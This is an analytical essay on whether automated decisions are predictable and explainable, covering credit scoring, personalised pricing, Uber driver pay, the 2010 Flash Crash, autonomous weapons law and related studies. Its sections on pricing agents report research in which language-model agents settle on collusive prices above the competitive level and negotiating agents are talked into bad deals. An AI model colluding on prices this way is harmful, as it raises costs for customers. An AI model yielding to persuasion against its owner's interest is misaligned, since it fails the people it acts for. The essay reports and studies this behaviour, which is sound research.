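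An applicant has less information before she applies. FICO publishes the rough weights of its credit score, which are 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of history and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit. Bednarz and Przhedetsky (2023), in *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It*, point out that people still don't know which behaviour FICO treats as good or bad within each category. Lenders then combine the score with other data, and applicants can't plan around factors they don't suspect. Some lenders have reportedly used college grades and the time of day of the application, and Australians have claimed that lenders refused them because they used takeaway services and digital subscriptions.

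Trade secrecy can leave the lender equally uninformed. Bednarz and Przhedetsky describe lenders that rent a scoring tool and can't inspect its model or data, so they must trust the supplier's description. Such a lender probably can't be sure that the reasons it gives for its decisions are accurate. Lenders do have a fair argument for using unusual data, though. People need a credit history to get a loan and often need a loan to get a credit history, so for those without one, other data may be the only way to show that they would repay.

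### A price for one customer

A lender and a borrower usually both want the loan repaid, whereas a seller and a buyer disagree about the price from the start. Many prices vary with time and demand but are the same for everyone who buys at a given moment. An individual price also depends on data about the customer, such as her past purchases, location or device, which the seller uses to estimate the most she would pay.

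Suppose an item costs the seller £15, and Anna would pay up to £30 for it and Ben up to £18. If the seller has to charge one price, it charges £30 and makes £15 from Anna, because at £18 it would make only £3 from each of them. Ben goes without. With individual prices of £30 and £18, the seller makes £18, Anna pays the same as before and Ben gets the item. Now suppose Ben would pay up to £25. The seller's best single price is then £25, which both would pay, for a profit of £20. Individual prices raise the profit to £25, but only by charging Anna £5 more.

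Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra randomly varied the prices that the recruitment site ZipRecruiter offered to employers. They report in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023) that personalized prices would raise expected profit by 19% over the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but customers as a whole would be worse off. These customers were businesses choosing a subscription, so the results could be different for groceries or flights.

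New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, passed in 2025, requires many sellers that use algorithms to set prices from customers' personal data to display a notice beside the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The Act exempts insurers and many financial institutions, and its definition of personal data excludes location data that a ride-hailing company uses only to calculate a fare from distance and time. EU law also requires online traders to tell consumers when they have personalised a price by automated means.

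Anna and Ben would see the same notice. Anna can't learn from it which data the seller used or whether other people are paying less. Nor can she use it to predict tomorrow's price or work out what she could change to get a better one. If most shops display the notice, she may stop reading it, as people did with cookie requests. It does give her a reason to compare prices elsewhere, and journalists and regulators can use it to decide which companies to investigate. Anna would find it more useful to see the price most other customers got, but sellers would resist showing her that because she would then be less willing to pay more.

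Individual pricing also exposes a weakness in the idea of a value-sensitive system. Detecting what matters to people protects them only if the system also gives their interests some weight. For example, software might correctly infer that a customer has to fly home tonight because her father is dying. A system that responded to this morally relevant fact would be value-sensitive in one sense, but if its purpose is to find the most she will pay, it will respond by raising the fare.

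### How Uber's pay changed in Britain

Platforms can set individual pay much as sellers set individual prices. Veena Dubal, a legal scholar who spent years studying ride-hailing drivers in California, calls this "algorithmic wage discrimination". In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), she describes workers who get different hourly pay for broadly similar work, under changing formulas that use data about each worker's behaviour. She argues that this violates the long-standing expectations that equal work earns equal pay and that people can tell what their work will earn. She compares it to gambling. She prefers a ban to disclosure because a driver who knew the formula would still have an unstable income.

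*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, provides some of the best data on such a system. Uber used to calculate fares in Britain from time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, and by that summer had extended it to the rest of the country. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently, partly according to factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers no longer see the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask passengers about it.

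The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps drivers use their legal right to a copy of their data. They combined the records of 258 drivers, covering over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Drivers helped choose what to measure. One of their concerns was waiting time, which Uber doesn't count as work, although in 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that it is. The table gives the study's results, with pay adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel and insurance.

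| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

Uber has said that its share remained stable when averaged over a week. The study's findings partly support this, since the mean share was still 25%. But the average percentage can stay the same while the company keeps more of the total money. For example, if Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £1 + £16 = £17 out of £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found that Uber took a larger share of more expensive trips, sometimes more than half the fare.

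The amount Uber kept from each hour of trips after paying the driver rose by 38%, from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 after the change. Some of this increase may be inflation, because British prices rose steeply between these periods and the comparison doesn't appear to adjust for that.

Of 114 drivers with records for the whole year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before and didn't clearly differ in hours worked or experience, though those who earned more afterwards tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. This fits Dubal's description of unequal pay for similar work, but it doesn't establish that Uber offers each driver the least they would accept. Uber's chief executive did tell investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the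 right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour.

The drivers volunteered their data, and people with grievances may have been more willing to do so. Binns and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes at the time, such as growth in the number of drivers.

### Could drivers predict their pay?

To measure predictability, the researchers trained models on one year's trips to predict pay in another year from over 60 facts about each trip. They scored each model on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that guess. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on trips from 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers had learned over the years about which trips pay well may no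 longer help them.

Their other results make this conclusion doubtful. Models trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023 and 0.83 on trips from 2024, which suggests that the old patterns were still useful. Uber also changed how it recorded fares and commission in February 2022, so the 2022 model's very poor score may partly reflect the change in records rather than a change in pay.

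A model trained on 2023 data also scored 0.89 on 2024 data, so the new system is fairly predictable to somebody with the combined records of hundreds of drivers, but a single driver has only his own trips. The models were given the duration and distance of each trip, while a driver deciding whether to work on Friday evening has to guess which trips he will get and how long he will wait between them. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the study spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers.

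### Do flexible prices match supply to demand?

Operators argue that fixed prices would leave people stranded. When a concert ends, thousands of people want a car at once, and a higher price encourages drivers to come while some passengers wait or take the train. Good evidence supports this. Jonathan Hall, Cory Kendrick and Chris Nosko, two of whom worked for Uber, studied 26 minutes early on New Year's Day 2015 when a technical fault switched off Uber's higher prices in New York. Waiting times rose, and far fewer requests ended in a ride.

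In *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, the economist Juan Camilo Castillo used Uber's data from Houston to estimate what would happen if prices didn't respond to demand. He found that surge pricing benefits passengers and the market as a whole but leaves drivers slightly worse off overall.

This evidence supports prices that vary with time and place. A company could announce such prices, telling drivers and passengers, for example, that trips from the stadium pay 1.8 times the normal rate until midnight. The argument is strongest when drivers know the price in advance, because they can't respond to a price they don't know about. The argument gives no obvious reason to hide the passenger's fare or to offer two nearby drivers different pay for the same trip.

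The British results are hard to reconcile with the operators' argument. Under the fixed commission, a higher fare meant proportionally higher pay, so drivers had a reason to go where passengers would pay most. After the change, trips on which Uber took a larger share had higher fares but paid drivers less per minute. Drivers also spent more time waiting, which suggests that supply and demand weren't better matched, although the recruitment of new drivers could also explain the longer waits. Waiting drivers cost Uber very little, and passengers like having a car nearby.

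### When unpredictability is profitable

A lender gains little from surprising applicants, except perhaps by making its rule harder to game, but a platform that sets individual pay can gain a good deal from surprising workers. Suppose one driver would take a certain trip for £8 and another would hold out for £12. To get both drivers at a single published rate, the platform has to pay each of them £12, for a total of £24. If it can estimate what each would accept, it can pay one £8 and the other £12, for a total of £20. The £4 saving depends on the first driver not finding out what the second one gets, because he might then hold out for £12 as well.

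Uncertainty can also make drivers less selective about trips. Some drivers in the British study suspected that the app offered them fewer trips after they turned some down. One said this was "indirectly forcing the driver to accept". The study doesn't establish whether Uber's system does this, but a driver who can't rule it out may accept a badly paid trip, which benefits the company even if the suspicion is wrong.

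A driver has no general right to know tomorrow's demand, and uncertainty about pay is a normal business risk when nobody knows how many people will want a taxi. But if pay is uncertain because the company withholds what it knows, the uncertainty shifts money from the driver to the company, so the company has little reason to reduce it voluntarily.

### Software that manages employees

Similar problems affect people who do small online tasks such as labelling data, many of them for the companies that train AI systems. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 papers on this work and found frequent reports of unpaid waiting time, accounts suspended without notice and no effective way to complain.

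Ordinary employers use such software too. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries about software that automates tasks such as scheduling, monitoring or evaluating staff. About 90% of American firms used at least one such tool, as did an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but more than a quarter were concerned that they couldn't easily follow the software's logic, and a similar share were concerned that it was unclear who was accountable. The figures include quite simple tools, and the survey covered only managers, so the workers whose shifts the software sets might answer differently.

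An employee's contract usually fixes her hourly wage, so scheduling software can affect her hours and income but not normally her rate of pay. A platform worker often has no fixed rate, so a lack of transparency harms her more.

### What the Platform Work Directive grants

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 addresses many of these complaints. It applies to platform work in the EU, so it doesn't cover the British drivers. A platform must tell its workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about their work and pay, along with the main parameters and their relative importance. Workers can get an explanation of a significant decision that software made or supported. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons. Workers can also ask for a review of a decision, and the platform normally has two weeks to reply.

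The directive also requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close an account, and it bans platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations. Countries must also presume that someone is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform controls and directs the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Employee status could matter more to many drivers than any explanation, because it generally brings a minimum wage and paid holiday.

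Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Directives bind governments rather than private companies, so a courier generally can't enforce these rights against a platform until her country passes the necessary rules.

Even where those rules are in force, platforms can pay workers different amounts for similar trips. A list of main parameters might tell a driver that location, time and demand affect his pay, and that location matters most. He still couldn't calculate what the next trip should pay or see how much of the fare the company keeps. A Colorado law on ride-hailing is narrower but more useful for that purpose, since it requires companies to give drivers information about the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip. A driver who knows the fare can subtract his own pay to find the company's share. In Britain, working out that share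 took the combined records of 258 people.

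## Do the criteria fit automated markets and a largely automated economy?

A ride-hailing driver deals with one company's software, but in financial markets and online shops, programs often interact with each other. Someone who knows how each program works may still be unable to predict what they will do together.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and for shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its description of the main steps in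 the crash and analyse the trading records.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale was taking.

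High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts at first but soon were selling too, often to one another. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This trading added little real demand, but it raised the volume, and the fund's program reacted to volume. For example, if traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the 9% rule sets a target of 900 for the next, but the target rises to 7,200 if they pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 80,000. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day.

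Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the E-Mini had dropped 5.1% in 13 minutes, and standing offers to buy totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling because their sellers could find few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below the shares' 2:40 prices. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

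The fund's program was highly predictable and transparent, since anyone who knew its rule and the last minute's volume could calculate how much it would try to sell next. It followed its users' instructions, so a test of the program alone might have found no fault. The danger came from how its rule interacted with other traders' reactions, which no operator could discover by reading its own program's code.

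Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. These traders were much more likely than traditional market makers to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before the price moved. The paper isn't fully independent confirmation of the official account, because all four researchers had worked for the futures regulator and the official report drew partly on an early version of their analysis.

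### Halts, tests and off-switches

American exchanges already had market-wide circuit breakers, rules that stop trading after a large fall, but none triggered that day, according to the official finding quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. The SEC gives the lowest threshold at the time as a 10% fall in the Dow, and TD Ameritrade puts the actual fall at 9%.

*Stock Market Circuit Breakers* sets out the lower thresholds that the exchanges have used since 2013. Before 3:25 p.m., all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. A separate rule prevents trades in a single share outside a band around its average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. This rule addresses the trades at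 absurd prices in 2010, which a halt in E-Mini trading alone didn't prevent.

The market-wide halts took effect on four days in March 2020. Morris (2020) reported in *Wall Street circuit breakers* that on the first of these days, the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold less than five minutes after trading began. Because the thresholds are public, traders can predict a halt even when they can't predict prices. But people who see the market down 6% may therefore hurry to sell before the halt. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses because these stop traders from racing to sell ahead of one another. The recovery after the five-second pause in 2010 supports this, but a single case can't establish that the pause caused the recovery.

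Some regulators also impose duties on trading firms. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is the British version of an EU regulation. Before a firm uses a trading program, it must have methods to ensure that the program doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. Automatic limits must block orders with extreme prices or sizes, and staff must watch the trading as it happens. The firm also needs an off-switch that immediately cancels any or all of its outstanding orders. Once a year, it must test whether its systems can handle twice its highest volume of the past six months.

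These duties might not have stopped the fund's program. A limit that blocked orders more than 10% below the starting price would have let its E-Mini orders through, because the price fell by only about 5%. A test at twice the highest recent volume shows whether a firm's computers can handle the load, but it can't show how competitors' programs will react, because the firm doesn't have those programs. An off-switch can make matters worse if the firm is one of the few still buying, because cancelling its orders leaves sellers with even fewer buyers. The regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut a program down without disrupting the market.

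In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, says that a firm that splits a big order into small ones should apply its limits to the whole order as well as to each piece. Otherwise, a program could sell 75,000 contracts a few hundred at a time without reaching a limit. ESMA also advises firms to consider retesting a program after retraining it, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change.

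Unlike most other proposals for automated markets, trading controls have been tested in real crashes, with mixed results. In 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed firms' limits on orders, following a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries. It found that most firms had such limits but did not always set and manage them robustly.

### How pricing programs keep prices high

In the Flash Crash, traders suffered because nobody could predict how the programs would interact. Customers can also suffer when programs predict each other too well.

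Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them £10, to 100 customers a week. If both charge £14, each sells 50 kettles and makes £200. One shop could cut its price to £13, sell all 100 and make £300 that week. But if its rival responds by cutting to £11, and both stay there for four weeks, each makes only £50 a week. Over the five weeks, the shop that cut its price first makes

£300 + 4 × £50 = £500,

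when it could have made £1,000 by leaving the price alone. A program that has learned to expect this response will keep charging £14. The shops haven't agreed on anything, so a law against price-fixing agreements may not apply, but customers pay £4 above cost.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for cases where software produces prices above the competitive level without anyone designing it to collude. Calvano and colleagues demonstrated this in simulations in 2020 with Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest long-run reward. Their programs punished a rival's price cut with several rounds of low prices, then gradually raised them again. Sceptics replied that Q-learning trains too slowly for real shops to use and that competitors could easily exploit it.

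Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two simulated firms a language model to set its price in every round. The models saw both firms' past prices and their own sales. Their instructions told them in ordinary words to maximise long-term profit, and didn't mention collusion, retaliation or that the competitor was a computer. The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. In a 2026 version of the paper, the researchers report the same result with GPT-5.2.

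Small differences in the instructions had large effects. One version repeated that the firm should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to monopoly levels. A shop owner could write either instruction without meaning to harm customers, so a regulator would have trouble deciding which instructions to forbid.

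Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models' written reasoning affected their prices. They stopped a simulation, replaced a model's latest reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. Prices rose substantially, so the written reasoning was at least one cause of the prices, even though such reasoning often leaves out what influenced an answer, as the experiments with hints showed.

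Sellers can also raise prices without changing how they respond to each other's prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models ran simulated firms that sold several goods and chose how much of each to produce. The models divided the market between them.

### The same model with different settings

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. They found that the outcome depends heavily on how a seller sets up its agent.

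| Sellers in the simulated market | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Two conventional learning programs | Usually close to the competitive price, though often only after a very long time |
| Two language models that set a price every round after seeing the full price history | Prices can stay well above the competitive level |
| Two language models that choose a range of prices every 25 rounds from summaries of past results | Prices move towards the competitive level |
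| Two language models with different settings | One may keep its price high while the other regularly undercuts it, with both above cost |

Conventional programs that learned only from their own profits needed a median of about 600,000 rounds to settle near the competitive price. That would take almost 14 months for a shop that changed its price once a minute. Some programs could see the rival's price and calculate what every other price would have earned. Two of these settled within 10,000 rounds, or about a week. But two copies of one conventional program, UCB, kept prices almost at the maximum the simulation allowed.

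Information about competitors' prices therefore helped conventional programs reach competitive prices sooner, while language models that saw the full price history could keep prices high. The settings in the table differ in several ways, so the price history may not be the only cause of this difference. The results still support Bichler and colleagues' warning that an auditor who checks only the model and its instructions could miss what makes prices rise.

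### Petrol stations in Germany

All of these markets were simulations with few sellers and simple products. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had bought it from sudden changes in how they set prices. They used decisions by the brands' headquarters to separate the software's effect from the effects of whatever led a station to adopt it.

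Margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, rose only at stations with local competitors. Where there were two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. In an earlier working paper, Assad and her co-authors put the increase at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for pairs of stations that both adopted the software. If a station's margin was 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add about €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

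If the software had only helped stations judge what drivers would pay, a station with no competitors should have gained too. The pattern fits the kettle example better, because one program can't keep prices high if its rival keeps undercutting it. But the researchers inferred which stations used the software and couldn't see how it worked, so the study doesn't establish that the programs punished price cuts as they do in simulations.

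More transparency wouldn't necessarily help drivers. If a station publishes its pricing rule, a competitor learns exactly how the station will respond to a price cut. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that tells clients to keep their pricing algorithms secret, partly because regulators could treat disclosure as communication with competitors. Showing the software to a regulator in confidence would be safer. Companies may still be unable to explain it, but "'The model did it' is not compliance," as Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice has warned them.

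### Agents that buy and sell for people

The pricing agents in these simulations benefited their firms at customers' expense. Customers can use agents too, but then they need to know whether their agents will get them a good deal.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate for both buyers and sellers. Some models got much better deals than others, so a customer with a weaker model could pay more for the same product. Agents also sometimes overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market where customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so answering quickly gave businesses 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

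In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Employees persuaded it to give discounts, and it sold some items for less than they had cost. In Fish's simulations, by contrast, language models kept prices too high for customers. This may be partly because those models were responding to competing programs, which can't ask for discounts.

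Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But an agent's performance against other software doesn't show its owner how it will treat people who try to persuade it. Even repeated attempts at the same task can end differently, as the agent reliability study found. The agents could fail their users just by taking the first offer, without working for anyone else.

### Can prices steer an automated economy?

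A much larger step would be to let machines run all production. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, considers an economy in which no human makes or manages anything. He suggests that people could still steer it by what they buy. Purchases work like votes on what the machines should produce, and the economy's aim is to maximise

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …,

where each *x* is the amount of a good that reaches consumers and each *p* is its price. He uses a result by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich to show that a central planner with this aim and competing agents seeking profit would, under certain conditions, arrive at the same plan.

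Suppose bakeries turn a kilo of grain into a loaf that sells for £2, and breweries turn a kilo of grain into a bottle of beer that also sells for £2. Consumers don't buy grain, so it has no shop price, but at an internal price of £2 a kilo, both businesses break even. McAllester, following Kantorovich, calls this internal price a shadow price. Then people want more beer, and a bottle goes up to £3. Brewing now makes a profit of £1 a bottle, which is a signal to move grain from bread to beer. As grain moves, the price of beer falls because there is more of it, and the price of bread rises because there is less, until both businesses break even again. The general theorem is that a plan meets the condition for being optimal exactly when there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit.

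The condition is weaker than it sounds, as McAllester acknowledges, because it only compares a plan with small changes to it. A good that nobody yet offers to consumers also counts as having a price of zero, so a plan can pass even if people would gladly buy something new. He leaves open how the economy would reach a good plan, and whether the software in charge would keep pursuing the right aim as the economy changed. The paper presents a mathematical model that nobody has tested on an economy.

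The pricing experiments also suggest the break-even condition may be hard to meet. Two agents that keep a £10 kettle at £14 both make a steady profit, and customers who won't pay £14 go without a kettle they would have bought at £11. The software then gets a distorted signal of what people want.

### Who gets the votes?

McAllester concedes that rich people have more votes in this system, although poor people's needs are more pressing. Suppose the same resources could produce either a watch that a rich man would buy for £300, or medicine for nine patients who can afford £20 each. The medicine counts for only £180, so the machines make the watch. If incomes were equal and each patient could pay £60, the medicine would count for £540.

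McAllester thinks prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, but he then sets questions of fairness aside. The assumption of equal income matters a great deal in an economy without jobs, because people's income, and with it their influence over production, would depend on who owned the machines and what the government paid out. Prices can't settle how income is distributed, because they depend on that distribution. Even equal incomes wouldn't be enough for someone whose medical treatment costs more than a year's income, and McAllester accepts that people in poor health have different needs.

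A further objection, which he doesn't discuss, is that people value many things they don't buy. A factory's smoke harms neighbours who may never buy its products. A government could tax the smoke so that the machines treated it as a cost, but it would first have to decide how much clean air is worth without a market price to go by. Fair treatment is another thing people value but don't buy. If a lender refuses a loan applicant without giving a reason, she can't put pressure on it by taking her business elsewhere, because it has already refused her business. Prices could make an automated economy value-sensitive about goods such as kettles and beer, but people would still need laws to protect their interest in predictable decisions and honest explanations.

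### Deciding what people should keep doing

Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, argue that people should remain responsible for an economy's goals, its moral limits, unusual cases and the final override, and that automated transactions should leave records that others can audit. Their figures on AI investment, robots and electricity use measure how far automation has spread, not whether anyone can stop it. They acknowledge that worldwide data on how often people override such systems don't yet exist.

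Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, start earlier, with the decision whether to automate a job at all. Their protocol, from the Santander bank's AI laboratory, first requires a net benefit of at least 15%. It then scores four risks from 0 to 1: the loss of experienced judgement, less ability to recover when software fails, the chance that regulators will require human oversight, and damage to trust. If either of the first two scores is 0.70 or more, the job stays with humans. A high regulatory score means software does the work under human supervision, and a high trust score means software assists while a human decides.

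In one example, a British loan-approval job scores 0.85 for regulatory risk, so a human must supervise the software. In another, a bank-branch adviser's job scores 0.90 for trust because customers expect to meet a person, so the adviser keeps making the decisions. A job that scores 0.65 on all four risks passes each test, but its weighted average is above the stricter overall limit of 0.60, so it also needs human supervision.

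The protocol requires a bank to write down why it is automating a job, so an auditor can challenge its reasons. But it mostly counts risks to the bank. It has no separate score for whether applicants can predict decisions or get a useful explanation, and applicants benefit mainly where treating them badly might damage trust in the bank or bring in a regulator. The protocol isn't Santander's official policy, and the researchers have applied it only to simplified job profiles, using weights that come from discussions among the laboratory's own experts.

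One of its safeguards also seems too easy to satisfy. The protocol warns a bank when software does at least 80% of the work in a process, measured by time, but cancels the warning if the law requires a human at some step. A loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends would satisfy that condition. The experiment with recruiters, who put in less effort when their software was more accurate, suggests this could easily happen.

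A loan application can wait until someone has read it, but even an attentive supervisor could not have reviewed the trading of 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. People therefore have to control high-speed trading mainly through limits and halts that they set beforehand.

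## What changes in weapons, medicine and general-purpose AI agents?

Armed forces, like trading firms, have to control some of their software mainly through limits that people set beforehand. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons at the UN, describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The operator may still have described the target in advance. But she will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where, as ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

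### Why the law of war needs forecasts

A commander must aim an attack at a specific military target, and must not attack if she expects harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also treats an attack as indiscriminate if nobody can limit the weapon's effects as the treaty requires. A commander who has no idea what a weapon will hit can't make these judgements, so predictability is a condition of using it lawfully. A private lender usually breaks no law when its decisions surprise applicants.

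Arthur Holland Michel distinguishes technical from operational predictability in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in the field matches its performance in tests. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the system's specific actions, which depends on the surroundings as well as the system. A drone may recognise tanks equally well in every test and still surprise its operators, because they don't know how many tanks it will find or what will be parked beside them.

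Holland Michel treats understandability, or how well a particular person can make sense of a system, as separate from predictability. With a long enough test record, a commander can predict a weapon's behaviour without understanding it. She most needs to understand it when conditions differ from those in the tests and she has to judge whether the difference matters.

The same weapon can be lawful in one operation and unlawful in another. Suppose a weapon hunts for military lorries and wrongly attacks one in every 50 civilian lorries it meets. For every 100 square kilometres it patrols, it meets two civilian lorries an hour. If it patrols 10 square kilometres for half an hour, the expected number of wrongful strikes is

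2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.002.

If it patrols 500 square kilometres for a day, the number is

2 × 5 × 24 × 0.02 = 4.8.

The weapon's accuracy is the same in both operations, so accuracy tests alone can't show whether a commander may use it. Under the experts' draft, states should therefore restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also make sure that operators can deactivate the weapon in time and that it can't significantly change its own mission parameters.

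A good forecast isn't enough either. The commander in the second operation might be quite sure the weapon will destroy about five civilian lorries, without knowing which five. The draft prohibits using a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", and she has anticipated the effects but not limited them.

In weapons law, the commander needs to predict what a weapon will do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted decisions to be predictable to the people governed by them, but an army doesn't want its enemy to foresee an attack. Civilian drivers would like to know what makes the weapon mistake their lorries for military ones, but publishing that would also teach the enemy how to disguise its own lorries. The drivers' safety therefore depends on the commander's prediction, which they can't check.

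### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The proposal is about effects, so it doesn't seem to require explaining every number in a neural network, though states could disagree widely about what counts as "sufficiently".

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) comments on a later draft, from July 2026, which also required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC sees this requirement and the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit as a way to put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

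The ICRC wants two further limits on autonomous weapons. The first would allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target, but it could be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes, whereas a tank would still be a military object. The second would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not risk killing civilians or fighters who are wounded or surrendering.

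The second proposal is about value-sensitivity. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands may no longer be attacked, and a weapon that can't recognise this could kill somebody the law protects. A lender can send an unusual application to a loan officer and wait a week for a decision, but an autonomous weapon attacks without human review. The ICRC would therefore keep such weapons out of situations that require this kind of recognition.

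### Where the states stand

Russia opposes new restrictions. Its delegate argued at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law already applies in full, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions, and thought that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the law of war is meant to prevent. He would let each state decide what form human control takes. More precise weapons might kill fewer bystanders, but that is a reason to allow weapons whose effects a commander can anticipate, and the draft doesn't prohibit those.

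Austria told the same meeting that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. It wanted a protocol that separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. China supported developing rules by consensus. According to a separate United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, accepted the experts' text only on the understanding that it creates no new obligations and is not a step towards a treaty.

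Even the word "predictability" has been controversial. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that in January 2026 some participants complained that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared from the draft. By July, paragraph 39 of the draft included such a requirement. In September the chair told delegates that some of them did not accept certain terms in that paragraph as agreed terms of the law of war, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript. He didn't name the terms, but they probably included predictability and explainability. He kept the paragraph and added wording to clarify what the terms required there. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

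The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then met in Geneva and finished early on 21 November. They gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Any new protocol needs the consent of all 128 parties, so some observers think supporters should prepare to negotiate elsewhere.

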